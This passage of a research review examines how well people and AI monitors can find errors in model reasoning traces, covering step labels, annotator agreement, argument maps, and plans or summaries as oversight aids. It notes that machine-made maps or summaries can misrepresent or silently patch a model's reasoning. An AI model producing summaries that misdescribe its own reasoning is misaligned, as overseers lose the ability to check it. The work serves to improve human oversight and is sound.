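*ReasoningFlow* (2026) sorts the segments of a trace by function, such as reasoning or planning. Its human annotators agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). They disagreed most often about whether a segment was reasoning at all. The annotators were four of the paper's authors, working from segments that one author had cut by hand, so ordinary readers would probably agree less.

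He, Li and colleagues (2025) used larger units in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* Their 1,236 traces averaged 4,418 tokens, and splitting them at blank lines produced too many steps for annotators, many of them trivial. The researchers had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, each covering one sub-task, with an average of 16 sections per trace. Annotators judged whether each section was correct and whether it was useful. On average, 27% of the sections were redundant, and about 68% of the passages in which a model reflected on its own work did not lead to the right answer. These rates may be higher than in typical traces, because the researchers selected traces that were likely to contain errors.

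Judging reasoning by section spares the reader many pointless verdicts, but an average section has about 280 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so a reader who finds a faulty one still has a fair amount of text to search. The annotators therefore also recorded the first wrong step in each faulty section.

### Labels that stop at the first mistake

Step labels began as a way to train models. Outcome supervision gives a model feedback only on its final answer, while process supervision gives it feedback on each step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They report that Uesato and colleagues had found in 2022 that both methods gave similar final accuracy on grade-school mathematics, with process supervision needing less data. Their own study used harder problems, a stronger model and many more labels.

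Their labellers saw a problem, its correct final answer and a solution by a version of GPT-4, with one step per line. They gave each step one of three labels:

- Neutral: the step is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contains only calculations that are easy to verify
- Positive: the step meets the neutral standard and also moves the solution forward
- Negative: anything else

If these instructions are read literally, a correct step should be labelled negative when its calculation is too hard to verify easily. The labels therefore measure both whether a step is correct and how easy it is to check. The paper's main text describes neutral steps less favourably, as ambiguous and possibly subtly misleading, so the meaning of the neutral label is not entirely clear.

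In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, people judged several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all were bad. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress. In the second phase, labellers worked through a complete solution and stopped at the first negative step. Zheng and colleagues give one reason to stop there, which is that later steps may be valid in themselves but build on the first mistake, as the total of 42 does in the clinic problem. Stopping there also saves labelling work, since one mistake is enough to show that a solution is wrong. However, the labels then don't record any later mistakes, or whether the model corrected the first one.

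OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. It trained on about 800,000 of the labels, after removing those used for quality checks and those for steps that labellers could not finish. To join the second phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

The labellers' task was easier than an overseer's. They knew the right final answer, and only 13% of the solutions in the second phase reached it, because the researchers chose convincing wrong solutions. So the labellers usually knew there was a mistake and only had to find it.

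The labels trained a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. The score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution with ten steps, each scored at 0.98, gets an overall score of 0.82, while one with fifty such steps gets 0.36. A long solution can therefore get a low score even if no step looks suspicious.

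Lightman and colleagues tested the process reward model by having it pick the best of many solutions to each of 500 new problems. Its picks were correct 78.2% of the time, more often than those made by majority vote or by an outcome reward model, which is trained on final answers. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting. Human verdicts on steps clearly contain information that a model can learn from. Later datasets give better evidence of how reliable those verdicts are.

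### How often experts agree

Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics to mark the earliest error, if any, in each solution. Even these experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve the problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts judged each solution, and a fourth and fifth joined if the first three disagreed. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. The table shows how often the first three agreed on the remaining solutions.

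| Source of problems | Average steps in flawed solutions | All three agree, flawed solutions | All three agree, sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 5.3 | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 6.8 | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 8.6 | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Part of the gap between the last two columns comes from how agreement is measured. Experts who think a solution is flawed must also choose the same step to agree, while those who think it is sound have only one possible answer. The table also overstates agreement because the researchers discarded about 30% of solutions. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions, or about 46% of all solutions if the discarded ones count as disagreements.

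*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports apparently better agreement on longer solutions, but only after annotators had discussed their disagreements. All three annotators agreed on 76.4% of 3,595 science and logic solutions, which averaged 13.7 steps. Those who disagreed at first saw each other's labels and reasons and had two rounds to change their minds. The researchers still discarded about 15% of solutions.

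People may agree that a solution contains an error but disagree about which step is wrong. In a pilot study reported in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators judged 18 physics solutions written by leading models. The models had numbered their own steps, with instructions to perform one logical operation in each. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Counting neighbouring steps as a match raised the second figure to 64%, but this looser standard also makes chance matches more common. When the researchers loosened the standard in the same way for AI monitors, the score expected from chance rose more than the actual score.

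The annotators disagreed most over exploratory reasoning. After the pilot, the rule was that trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false statement along the way is. Another rule was to mark the earliest false step, whatever its effect on the answer. For example, suppose step 2 mistakenly uses 2R for a height of R, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final number. The correct label is step 2, and a reader who names step 7 gets no credit.

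Omissions cause a different difficulty, because the mistake is not in any step. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts graded 200 model-written solutions to competition problems, most of them proofs. If a proof overlooked a whole case, they had to mark its last step as wrong. An overseer who goes to that step will find a conclusion and, as with highlights, will have to work out what is missing.

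*Hard2Verify* also reports how long checking took. Its 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, took an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and 63 minutes to review it. Some took up to four hours. Solutions averaged about nine steps, so the first grading alone took nearly ten minutes per step, even though the annotators had the official solutions.

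### Four ways to show the same steps

None of these datasets tests whether a better display would help. Zhou and colleagues tested this with much easier problems, taken from GSM8K. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and excluded four whose average time per item was below 20 seconds or above 400, leaving 125. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote correct and deliberately flawed solutions, and software turned each solution into four kinds of page. Each participant saw one kind of page and judged ten solutions, with no time limit and no chance to change a verdict after submitting it.

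| Format | What the reader saw | Correct verdicts | Faulty step named | Average seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Paragraphs with calculations | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | Blocks of text, shown one at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | Program-like lines with comments, and a panel of current values | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | Linked boxes running left to right, with text beneath | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

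All three interactive formats significantly outperformed plain text on accuracy and localisation after correction for multiple comparisons, though interactive text barely reached significance (p = 0.047 and p = 0.045). The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy, and no two formats differed significantly in time.

Because nine of the ten solutions were wrong, accuracy is a poor measure here. It still puts limits on the detection rate, though, since

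accuracy = 0.9 × detection rate + 0.1 × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate must lie between 0% and 100%, so the detection rate was between 71% and 82% for plain text and between 84% and 95% for the graph. These ranges don't overlap, so participants who used the graph flagged more of the flawed solutions. However, they may have been more inclined to flag any solution, and there were too few correct solutions to tell.

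The localisation results make suspicion an unlikely explanation. Graph readers flagged at most 24 percentage points more of the flawed solutions than plain-text readers did. The solutions had four to seven steps, so guessing the step in all those extra cases would have added no more than about 6 points, and the actual gap was 19. If the localisation figures cover only the solutions that readers flagged, extra guesses would have lowered graph readers' score. Either way, graph readers seem to have been better at finding the mistake.

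It is less clear that the graph itself caused the improvement. All three interactive pages placed the problem beside the solution, summarised its key facts, gave each variable its own colour and let readers play the steps one by one. Interactive text had these features but no graph, and its readers were 7.1 points more accurate than readers of plain text and 13.2 points better at localisation. With the graph, scores were another 5.0 and 5.9 points higher. Most of the improvement therefore came with the shared features, and the remaining gain in accuracy could be due to chance.

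The design doesn't isolate the effect of showing one step at a time either. In the clinic problem, a summary that read "afternoon: two nurses" beside the line "3 × 6 = 18" might expose the mistake even if all the steps appeared at once. The graph also differs from an argument map because its boxes hold steps of a calculation rather than claims with reasons for and against them.

Participants' opinions are a poor guide to which features helped. When asked whether showing one step at a time made the explanation clearer, 97% of graph users gave a neutral or positive rating, compared with 82% of interactive-text users and 57% of pseudo-code users. But the pseudo-code group did slightly better than the interactive-text group on both accuracy and localisation.

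The paper also reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for accuracy, localisation and response time. Three different measurements would almost never give identical values, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors. The result is especially hard to believe for response time, where the averages differed by at most 7 seconds and the standard deviations were around 40. The comparisons between pairs of formats have their own test values, so they may be sound, but someone should rerun the analysis from the raw data.

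Zhou and colleagues also compared the formats separately for each of the nine types of planted error and found no significant differences. They take this as a sign that the benefit applies to errors in general. But each comparison rests on about 31 judgements per format, which gives a standard error of roughly 10 points, so a format could help with some types of error and not others without the difference reaching statistical significance.

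Even so, the localisation results are good evidence that educated adults can usually find a planted mistake in a short school-level solution in about a minute, and that page layout noticeably affects how well they do this.

### Longer traces

There are reasons to doubt that these results carry over to traces with dozens or hundreds of steps. One is that false alarms add up. If a reader wrongly objects to a correct step with probability f, and each verdict is independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound trace of n steps is

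1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 2%, this comes to 13% for seven steps and 71% for 62 steps, the average number of steps in the traces split at words such as "now". Human verdicts aren't fully independent, so the real increase may be smaller.

Yeadon and colleagues saw something like this build-up in AI monitors. They had eight models judge physics solutions one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, and counted a solution as flagged if the monitor objected to any step. The weakest monitor flagged about 82% of the sound solutions. The monitors named the exact step in 20% of flawed solutions, versus 26% when they saw the whole solution. Hiding the later steps may account for part of the loss, and a person reading a finished trace would be able to see those steps.

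Locating errors also gets harder in longer records. The evidence comes mostly from AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a long series of actions. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students read records of failed runs and chose the step that caused the failure. When two students read the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, a little below the figure for the physics solutions. But counting choices up to five steps apart as agreement raised the rate only to 50.3%, and 38.1% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart. People who disagree about a short solution are still choosing between nearby steps, but many of these students had different explanations of what went wrong.

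Factors other than length also matter. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement on the critical step in one set of agent runs (Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For a second set, with longer runs and more code, kappa was 0.67, and that figure excludes runs on which no two of the three annotators agreed. Finding the cause of a failure is also harder than finding the first false statement, so people may do better on an equally long reasoning trace than these figures suggest.

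Reading time may be the most serious obstacle. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, which would take perhaps three hours to read. The researchers decided that reading every run in full without guidance would be too slow, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 suggest a few regions that might contain the error. With this guidance on where to look, annotators still judged the steps themselves, checking the suggestions against the record and correcting or rejecting them where necessary. Only one person annotated each run, so agreement between annotators is unknown. Measuring it might have revealed errors outside the suggested regions.

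## Do argument maps expose errors that text hides?

A premise missing from a written proof has no step of its own, so the experts who graded proofs for *Hard2Verify* had to record an overlooked case as an error in the last step. Whoever draws an argument map has to write the missing premise in its own box, and the reader can then ask whether it is true.

Most of the evidence about argument maps comes from critical thinking courses, where students learn to draw them. An overseer, however, would usually read a map drawn by a language model. Reading a map takes different skills from drawing one, and few experiments have tested reading.

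### From prose to boxes

*Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (Twardy, 2004) describes the method that students learned at the University of Melbourne. The mapper puts the main conclusion at the top and breaks the rest of the text into separate claims, with arrows from each claim to whatever it supports or opposes. The mapper then adds any premise the argument needs but the text omits, and marks it as an addition. For example, "Socrates is mortal because Socrates is human" needs the premise that all humans are mortal.

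The mapper must also decide which claims support a conclusion only in combination. "Socrates is human" does not support "Socrates is mortal" without "all humans are mortal", so the two premises form one reason and share one arrow. Claims that support a conclusion independently get an arrow each. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) puts claims in the same reason when each must be plausible for either to support the conclusion. Twardy found that drawing joint premises as separate reasons was the most common mistake, even among very bright students.

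Suppose the model had answered the clinic problem with, "In the morning they see 3 × 8 = 24 patients. In the afternoon they see 3 × 6 = 18 patients. The total is 42, and a colleague also gets 42." The map below shows that argument but omits the support for the morning figure.

- The nurses see 42 patients in the day.
  - First reason (two claims that work together):
    - They see 24 patients in the morning.
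    - They see 18 patients in the afternoon, because (three claims that work together):
      - 3 × 6 = 18.
      - Each nurse on duty sees 6 patients in the afternoon (from the question).
      - 3 nurses are on duty in the afternoon (unstated).
  - Second reason (independent of the first):
    - A colleague gets 42.
    - The colleague is reliable on sums like this (unstated).

Twardy's students used two rules, devised by Neil Thomason, to find unstated premises. The Rabbit Rule requires every meaningful term in a conclusion to appear in each reason for it. The Holding Hands rule requires every meaningful term in a premise to appear in another premise of the same reason or in the conclusion. Without the unstated premise, the "3" in "3 × 6 = 18" appears nowhere else in the afternoon argument. The mapper must therefore state what there are three of, and a reader can check that against the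 question.

The Holding Hands rule also helps if a language model supplies the premise and writes "two nurses work in the afternoon" or just "the nurses work in the afternoon". Both leave the 3 unmatched, so even simple software could flag them.

Once a reader sees that the premise about three nurses is false, the 18 has no support and the first reason for 42 fails, leaving only the colleague's figure. If the map had shown the three afternoon claims as separate reasons, a reader could cross out the false one and still see two arrows pointing to 18.

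The two rules compare words, so they miss errors of meaning. Twardy gives the example of an argument that bread is better than steak, because bread is better than nothing and nothing is better than steak. The argument passes both rules even though "nothing" has a different meaning in each premise.

Mapping is also slow. Twardy estimates that properly mapping a two-paragraph argument takes 30 minutes or more, and spent over an hour mapping a familiar argument by the philosopher David Hume. Van Gelder (2015) warns in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* that even philosophers can find it surprisingly difficult to map a text faithfully. People could not map every answer a model gives, so a machine would have to draw most of the maps.

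### What students gain from drawing maps

Twardy was sceptical of van Gelder's Melbourne method. He came from Monash University, whose philosophers had seen much smaller gains from their own teaching than van Gelder had from his. Twardy took over the Melbourne course of about 135 first-year students to find out how much of the difference came from van Gelder's enthusiasm. Their scores on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test rose by 0.72 standard deviations over one semester, compared with an average of about 0.8 under van Gelder. Students typically gain about 0.34 in their entire first year of university.

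This is good evidence that the course works without its founder. But Twardy had no control group, and the comparison classes had different teachers, materials and students.

Van Gelder later pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course with argument mapping. The average gain was about 0.7 standard deviations, and it was 0.85 in the 15 studies with the most intensive mapping. In other reviews, the gain from an ordinary semester at college was about 0.11, and the effect of critical-thinking teaching in general was 0.34. Van Gelder concludes that mapping is among the most effective known methods, but describes the analysis as work in progress and notes that many of the studies were unpublished. Nobody had yet run a large randomised trial comparing a mapping course with a similar course without maps. Comparing averages from different reviews is a weak substitute,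 because the students, tests and amount of practice differ.

Between 2013 and 2017, Cullen and colleagues studied 105 first-year students at Princeton University who took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped passages from philosophy papers. The control group was 56 other first-year students, recruited mainly from those who had wanted a place in the seminar but didn't get one. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. Seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and control students by 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). The seminar students started with slightly lower scores, and adjusting for this reduced their advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5.

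The researchers also had a grader mark 15 essays by seminar students and 44 by students from a philosophy lecture course, without knowing who had written them. The seminar students' essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher for structure, accuracy and understanding combined.

Cullen and colleagues cite research in which students took both the California test and LSAT questions, and gained only a third as much on the LSAT questions. They consider the California test unreliable, so the gains that Twardy and van Gelder report may be too high.

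The Princeton study still doesn't isolate the effect of the maps. Seminar students spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets and got detailed individual feedback, while the control students had no training in argument analysis. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from drawing diagrams. Their results are a reason to consider such a course for training overseers, but they provide little evidence about whether an untrained person will find more errors in a map than in a paragraph.

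### What readers gain from ready-made maps

Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010), in *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool*, gave 400 undergraduates ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think, presented as either text or a map. Those who read a map remembered more of the argument but did no better on a comprehension test.

*An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) reports further experiments by the same researchers. In the first, 131 students spent ten minutes studying 30 claims from the same argument, then handed the material in. For the memory test, they had to fill in the reasons and objections attached to particular claims. For the comprehension test, they had to say whether each of 12 claims was a reason for or an objection to the idea that computers can think.

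| Average score | Text | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, in a lecture hall (out of 28) | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Memory, alone in a booth (out of 28) | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Comprehension, in a lecture hall (out of 12) | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Comprehension, alone in a booth (out of 12) | 7.4 | 6.5 |

The memory advantage was statistically significant, at a little over half a standard deviation. The comprehension scores did not differ significantly, and all were close to the 6 expected from guessing.

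The comprehension result is surprising, because a map uses colours and labels to mark reasons and objections. But those marks show only how each claim relates to the one above it. An objection to an objection supports the main conclusion, so readers have to follow the whole chain to know whether a claim supports or opposes that conclusion. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that students may have concentrated on memorising because they knew they would be tested, and that readers may need training before maps help them understand arguments better.

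In the second experiment, 286 students had 15 minutes to study an argument about whether aggression has biological causes. When the argument had 30 claims, map readers averaged 10.8 out of 24 on the memory test and text readers averaged 7.8. When it had 50 claims, the averages were 6.5 and 5.3. Among the 199 students who came back a week later, the difference between maps and text was no longer significant.

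Remembering an argument better is of limited benefit to an overseer, who can keep the map on the screen, although it may help them compare distant parts of a long argument. None of these tests asked students to find a flaw.

Ready-made maps may also make arguments more persuasive. In an experiment by Cullen and Sharma, people who read an argument for a border wall as a map shifted towards supporting the wall by an average of 0.28 points, compared with 0.06 for those who read it as prose, though the difference was only borderline significant. To check whether diagrams simply look clever, they also tested a jumbled map, which arranged the same claims without regard to their logical relations. Its readers responded much like readers of the prose. This suggests that people take in the structure of a map, but an overseer needs a display that makes good arguments more convincing and bad ones less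 so.

### A test with wrong answers

The *GRAPHIONALE* experiment is much closer to an overseer's task, because some of its maps supported wrong answers. Wang and colleagues recruited 204 American adults online and randomly assigned them to verbal or visual problems, with explanations shown as maps or text. Each of the four groups had 46 to 57 people.

The verbal problems included using a list of someone's movements to work out when they could have visited a park, and keeping track of seven objects as people swapped them. The visual problems were matrix puzzles, in which people choose the image that completes a pattern. Each participant did 15 problems, 5 easy and 10 hard. They answered each problem, read the AI's explanation, and could then change their answer. The explanation supported a wrong answer in five of the problems, four of them hard.

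The table shows the effect of maps compared with text, in percentage points. Figures marked "about" are derived from the paper's regression coefficients and were not statistically significant.

| Map minus text | Verbal problems | Visual problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | −14.4 | about +11 |
| Wrong answers rejected and replaced with the right one (error correction) | +12.7 | −23.3 |
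| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | about +3 | +18.6 |
| All decisions that were appropriate | about +3 | −16.5 |

On hard verbal questions, argument maps reduced over-reliance by 19.9 points and increased error correction by 18.2 points. They made no clear difference on easy verbal questions, and on visual problems they did harm at both levels of difficulty.

On both verbal and visual problems, people gave better ratings to the format that led to worse decisions, so a company that chose its display from user feedback would have picked the wrong one. On verbal problems, map readers gave lower ratings than text readers for satisfaction, usability and how much they had learned, by 0.7 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. On visual problems, map readers gave higher ratings for satisfaction, engagement and helpfulness, by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Each person saw only one format, so nobody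 compared the two directly.

Even on verbal problems, maps had only a small effect on overall accuracy. Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. If the averages in the table carried over, using maps would lead the overseer to accept about 14 fewer wrong answers and reject about 23 more right ones. The estimate of 23 is uncertain, and the true number could easily be zero. If the estimate is right, maps would make sense where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

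The result for hard verbal problems is also based on only four wrong answers per person. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between people but not between questions, so one or two unusual questions could account for much of the effect. Someone should repeat the experiment with many more wrong answers.

### What the experiment compared

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a question and an answer, had it build an argument map, and used that map to produce both displays. The text version turned the main conclusions into headings and the premises into bullet points, so its readers also saw an argument that the model had already divided into single claims and put in order. This is a fair test of layout, but it doesn't compare a map with a model's original reasoning. It also can't show whether argument steps are a better unit than sentences, because both groups got argument steps.

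The map's boxes also held shortened claims, and readers could hide and reveal branches, so the gain on verbal problems could have come from the arrows, the shorter text, the controls or some combination. Testing one version with full sentences in the boxes and another with shortened claims in a list would help to separate these possible causes.

The maps also lacked an important feature of the classroom method, the grouping of premises that support a conclusion only together. The instructions to GPT-5.4 required a separate arrow for every premise, so joint premises looked the same as independent reasons. A reader who found one false premise could not tell from the arrows whether the conclusion still had support. Maps that grouped joint premises might have worked better, but the experiment did not test them.

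The errors may have been unusually easy to see. To get flawed explanations, the researchers had the model argue for wrong answers. Before the main experiment, two coders examined 60 such explanations for randomly chosen wrong answers. They found false or invented evidence in 43%, conclusions that didn't follow from valid evidence in 50%, and missing evidence in 17%. A model may argue more coherently for its own mistake than for a wrong answer picked at random.

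### Why visual problems were different

Wang and colleagues think a diagram helps when its structure matches that of the problem. In a verbal problem, each box can hold one inference, with arrows showing what it depends on, so a reader can follow the argument to the step where it goes wrong. But in a matrix puzzle, the evidence is in the images. A box might describe a colour progression as "31 → 59 → 87", and the reader has to match those numbers to shades of grey in the puzzle while following the map. Participants asked for highlights on the images themselves.

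Problem difficulty doesn't explain the reversal, since maps did harm even on easy visual puzzles. In the coders' sample, 10 of the 120 explanations for correct answers described visual details that people couldn't reliably check, but these don't explain the reversal either, because the text version would have contained the same claims.

The researchers also suggest that maps gave people a false sense of understanding, which replaced real checking. Map readers spent an average of 28.2 seconds on each visual problem, compared with 36.7 seconds for text readers, even though map readers rated the task as more demanding. If the researchers are right, map readers should have accepted more wrong answers, and the estimate for over-reliance did rise by about 11 points. But the clearer change was that they rejected more right answers, which is hard to explain by misplaced trust in the explanation.

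Perhaps many people couldn't use the visual maps and fell back on their own answers. That would also fit the drop in error correction, which was about twice as large as the rise in over-reliance, so map readers more often rejected a wrong answer and then chose another wrong one.

### Who benefits from a map

Before the experiment, participants answered four questions about how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. On verbal problems, the higher-scoring half accepted wrong answers 19.5 percentage points less often with maps than with text. The lower-scoring half showed no reliable difference between the formats. Wang and colleagues conclude that a map helps only readers who are willing to work through it.

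Their main analysis of this trait, which covered both kinds of problem, suggests a less favourable reading. As need for cognition rose, maps reduced over-reliance more but also increased under-reliance more. The trait had no significant link to the effect of maps on appropriate decisions overall. Maps may therefore have made people with a high need for cognition more sceptical of everything, rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Professional overseers may be more willing than online participants to study a map, but willingness alone might not make them more accurate.

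Map size is another limit. In an earlier design study with ten people, participants complained that large diagrams were tiring to navigate, and one suggested three or four layers with three to five boxes in each. That allows at most 20 boxes, while the small-model traces described earlier averaged 62 steps. Even with the smaller maps in the main experiment, about one in six map readers on verbal problems complained about complicated branching. *Socratrees* (Jeuris, 2018) describes a partial solution from online debating tools, which show only the claims connected to the one a reader has selected. This keeps the screen readable but makes errors that depend on distant parts of an argument harder to see.

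### Assumptions without arrows

A display can show assumptions without a full argument map. *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) describes a system for business decisions that sorts a model's reasoning into eight elements, including its purpose, assumptions, inferences and implications. Users can edit each element. The system also searches the user's documents for evidence about each claim and labels what it finds as supporting, neutral or contradictory.

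Thirteen people made one decision with Criticality and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro, and wrote a justification for each. Raters who didn't know which tool was used gave higher scores to the justifications written with Criticality. This is encouraging, but higher scores are not evidence that people noticed more of the model's mistakes. The design also can't show whether the listed assumptions, the editing or the evidence search made the difference.

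### Who checks the map?

A machine-made map can be clear and logical and still misrepresent the reasoning it came from. Wang and colleagues had two coders check a sample of 180 maps. The coders found structural faults in only five, all of which had too many arrows, and no mismatches between the shortened claims and the full sentences. But they could only judge whether a map made sense and whether its short and long versions agreed. They couldn't check whether it was faithful to a reasoning trace, because the model had built the maps from just a question and an answer.

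The team's early prototype did convert existing explanations into maps, but its instructions could change their content. The model had to rewrite each claim concisely, add implied premises where the logic needed them, and draw arrows only for support. If a trace raised a serious doubt and never resolved it, a map that followed these instructions could not show the doubt as an objection.

Classroom habits can cause problems too. Teachers tell students to interpret an author charitably, and Cullen and colleagues describe the unstated premises in their maps as charitable assumptions. Twardy's students often made such premises too strong. When mapping an argument about cognitive bias, for example, they wrote "People see what they expect", which describes delusion rather than bias. In a map of a model's reasoning, such a premise could make a sound argument look wrong.

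Too much charity is more dangerous for an overseer than too little. Suppose a proof omits one case, and the mapping model adds the premise "the remaining case works in the same way", so the map looks complete. A reader might still question the premise if the display marks it as an addition, but without that mark the reader would think it was in the original proof.

Some checks are easy to automate. Software can link each box to the sentence it came from, mark boxes that have no source, and list the sentences left out of the map. It can also apply the Rabbit and Holding Hands rules. It takes judgement to decide whether premises work together or whether an added premise is the right one, and people often disagree. When Twardy's students mapped a short newspaper letter that mocked the idea that Shakespeare was Italian, they could not even agree on its conclusion.

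Checking every map by hand would take longer than reading the traces, so an overseer would have to rely on samples. Trained people could map a random selection of traces without seeing the machine's maps, then compare the two sets. They should look most closely for flaws in the traces that the machine fixed in its maps, because someone who reads only the maps can't find them.

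## Can people judge reasoning from a plan or a summary?

A plan or a summary is much quicker to read than a list of steps or an argument map, because it leaves out most of the inferences. An overseer with thousands of answers to check may not have time for anything longer. How well the overseer can judge the reasoning depends on whether the errors are in the part that the plan or summary includes.

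A model writes a plan before it starts, to set out what it will do. It also writes a list of subproblems beforehand, but as questions that it then answers in order. It writes a summary afterwards to describe what it did.

In the clinic problem, the plan was sound but the total was wrong. A different plan, such as "Multiply the three nurses by the 14 patients each sees in a day", would have exposed the mistake. It treats every nurse as present all day, so a reader could reject it before the model did any arithmetic. A list of subproblems might include "How many nurses work in the afternoon?", and the reader could compare the model's answer with the question. If the list went straight to "How many patients do they see in the afternoon?", the reader would have to notice that a question was missing.

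| What the reader sees | Errors it can reveal | Errors it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A wrong goal, an unsuitable method, a missing task | Anything that goes wrong when the model carries out the plan |
| List of subproblems | A missing or irrelevant question | Wrong answers to the right questions, unless the answers appear too |
| Summary | A wrong result, or a claim that conflicts with the source | Mistakes in steps that the summary skips or misreports |

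A summary can also misdescribe the model's reasoning. Suppose it read, "Allowing for the absent nurse, they see 42 patients." Without the trace, a reader would have to redo the calculation to discover that the model hadn't allowed for the absence.

### Adding a plan to the working

The six-format experiment by Lim and colleagues tested whether a plan or a list of subproblems helps people who can also see the working. Its 50 participants, recruited from university classes, read traces that GPT-5 had written in response to different prompts. For plain chain-of-thought, the model had to think step by step. For Plan-and-Solve, it had to write a plan and then carry it out, and for Least-to-Most, it had to list subproblems and then solve them in order. The other three formats were a direct answer, several sampled chains with a vote on the answer (self-consistency), and a general template applied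 to the problem (Buffer of Thoughts).

The problems were school arithmetic, logic puzzles and factual questions that required combining several passages. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats, which left 27 of 140. They planted one error in some of the traces. For the error task, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. Participants could name a faulty step, answer "No error" or answer "I cannot determine".

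| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Right step, when the reader named one | Right step, of all flawed traces | Voted most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 96.2% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% | 6% |
| Plain chain-of-thought | 91.7% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 87.5% | 22% |
| Self-consistency | 93.5% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 0% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 95.8% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 50.0% | 26% |
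| Least-to-Most | 92.3% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 73.1% | 22% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 96.3% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 44.4% | 14% |

Participants noticed nearly all the errors in every format. With plain chain-of-thought, they objected to sound traces least often and located the errors best.

The false-alarm result is weak. The rates of 7.7% and 19.2% are two and five responses out of 26, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. The researchers also counted "I cannot determine" as flagging an error, so some of these false alarms may have come from people who were only unsure.

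The localisation result is stronger. When participants named a step, they were right 21 times out of 22 with plain chain-of-thought and 12 times out of 21 with Plan-and-Solve. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance (p ≈ 0.004), although this is one of fifteen possible comparisons between formats. However, the Plan-and-Solve responses covered only six flawed traces, with about four readers each, so two traces with a debatable error location could explain most of the misses. None of the 12 people who found the right step in these traces identified the right type of error, compared with about half for plain chain-of-thought, which also suggests that something was unusual about the traces.

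The problems also differed between formats. For factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts traces, so Least-to-Most and Plan-and-Solve readers had different mixes of errors to find.

Showing the same problem six times probably made the task easier. A participant who worked out the answer from the first trace could use it to check the other five, which may be why detection was so high throughout. The random order prevents this from favouring any one format, but an overseer would normally see each problem only once.

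The experiment found no evidence that adding a plan to a short trace helps people check it. The traces averaged just under four steps, so a plan saves the reader very little effort. Participants also saw the full steps under every plan, so the experiment didn't test how well they would have done with the plan alone.

Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that structure helped. But they changed a solution's layout and added interactive features, whereas Lim and colleagues changed the prompt, which also changed the wording, length and level of detail.

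Lim and colleagues stress that the most popular format, Plan-and-Solve, did badly, but it received only 13 votes, compared with 11 each for plain chain-of-thought and Least-to-Most. Participants' opinions were also partly right. They most often chose plain chain-of-thought as easiest for detecting errors and Least-to-Most as easiest for locating them, and those two formats had the best localisation rates. They were less accurate about critical evaluation, for which they most often chose Least-to-Most, the format with the most false alarms.

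The researchers also warn that readers can trust a popular format highly and have little desire to verify it. On five-point scales, Plan-and-Solve averaged 3.88 for willingness to rely on the reasoning and 2.64 for verification, where 5 means "I would not verify it". But plain chain-of-thought averaged 4.04 and 2.44, so the warning applies almost equally to the format that did best. The researchers had planted no errors in the rated traces, so high trust in them was not a mistake.

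### Approving a plan before an agent acts

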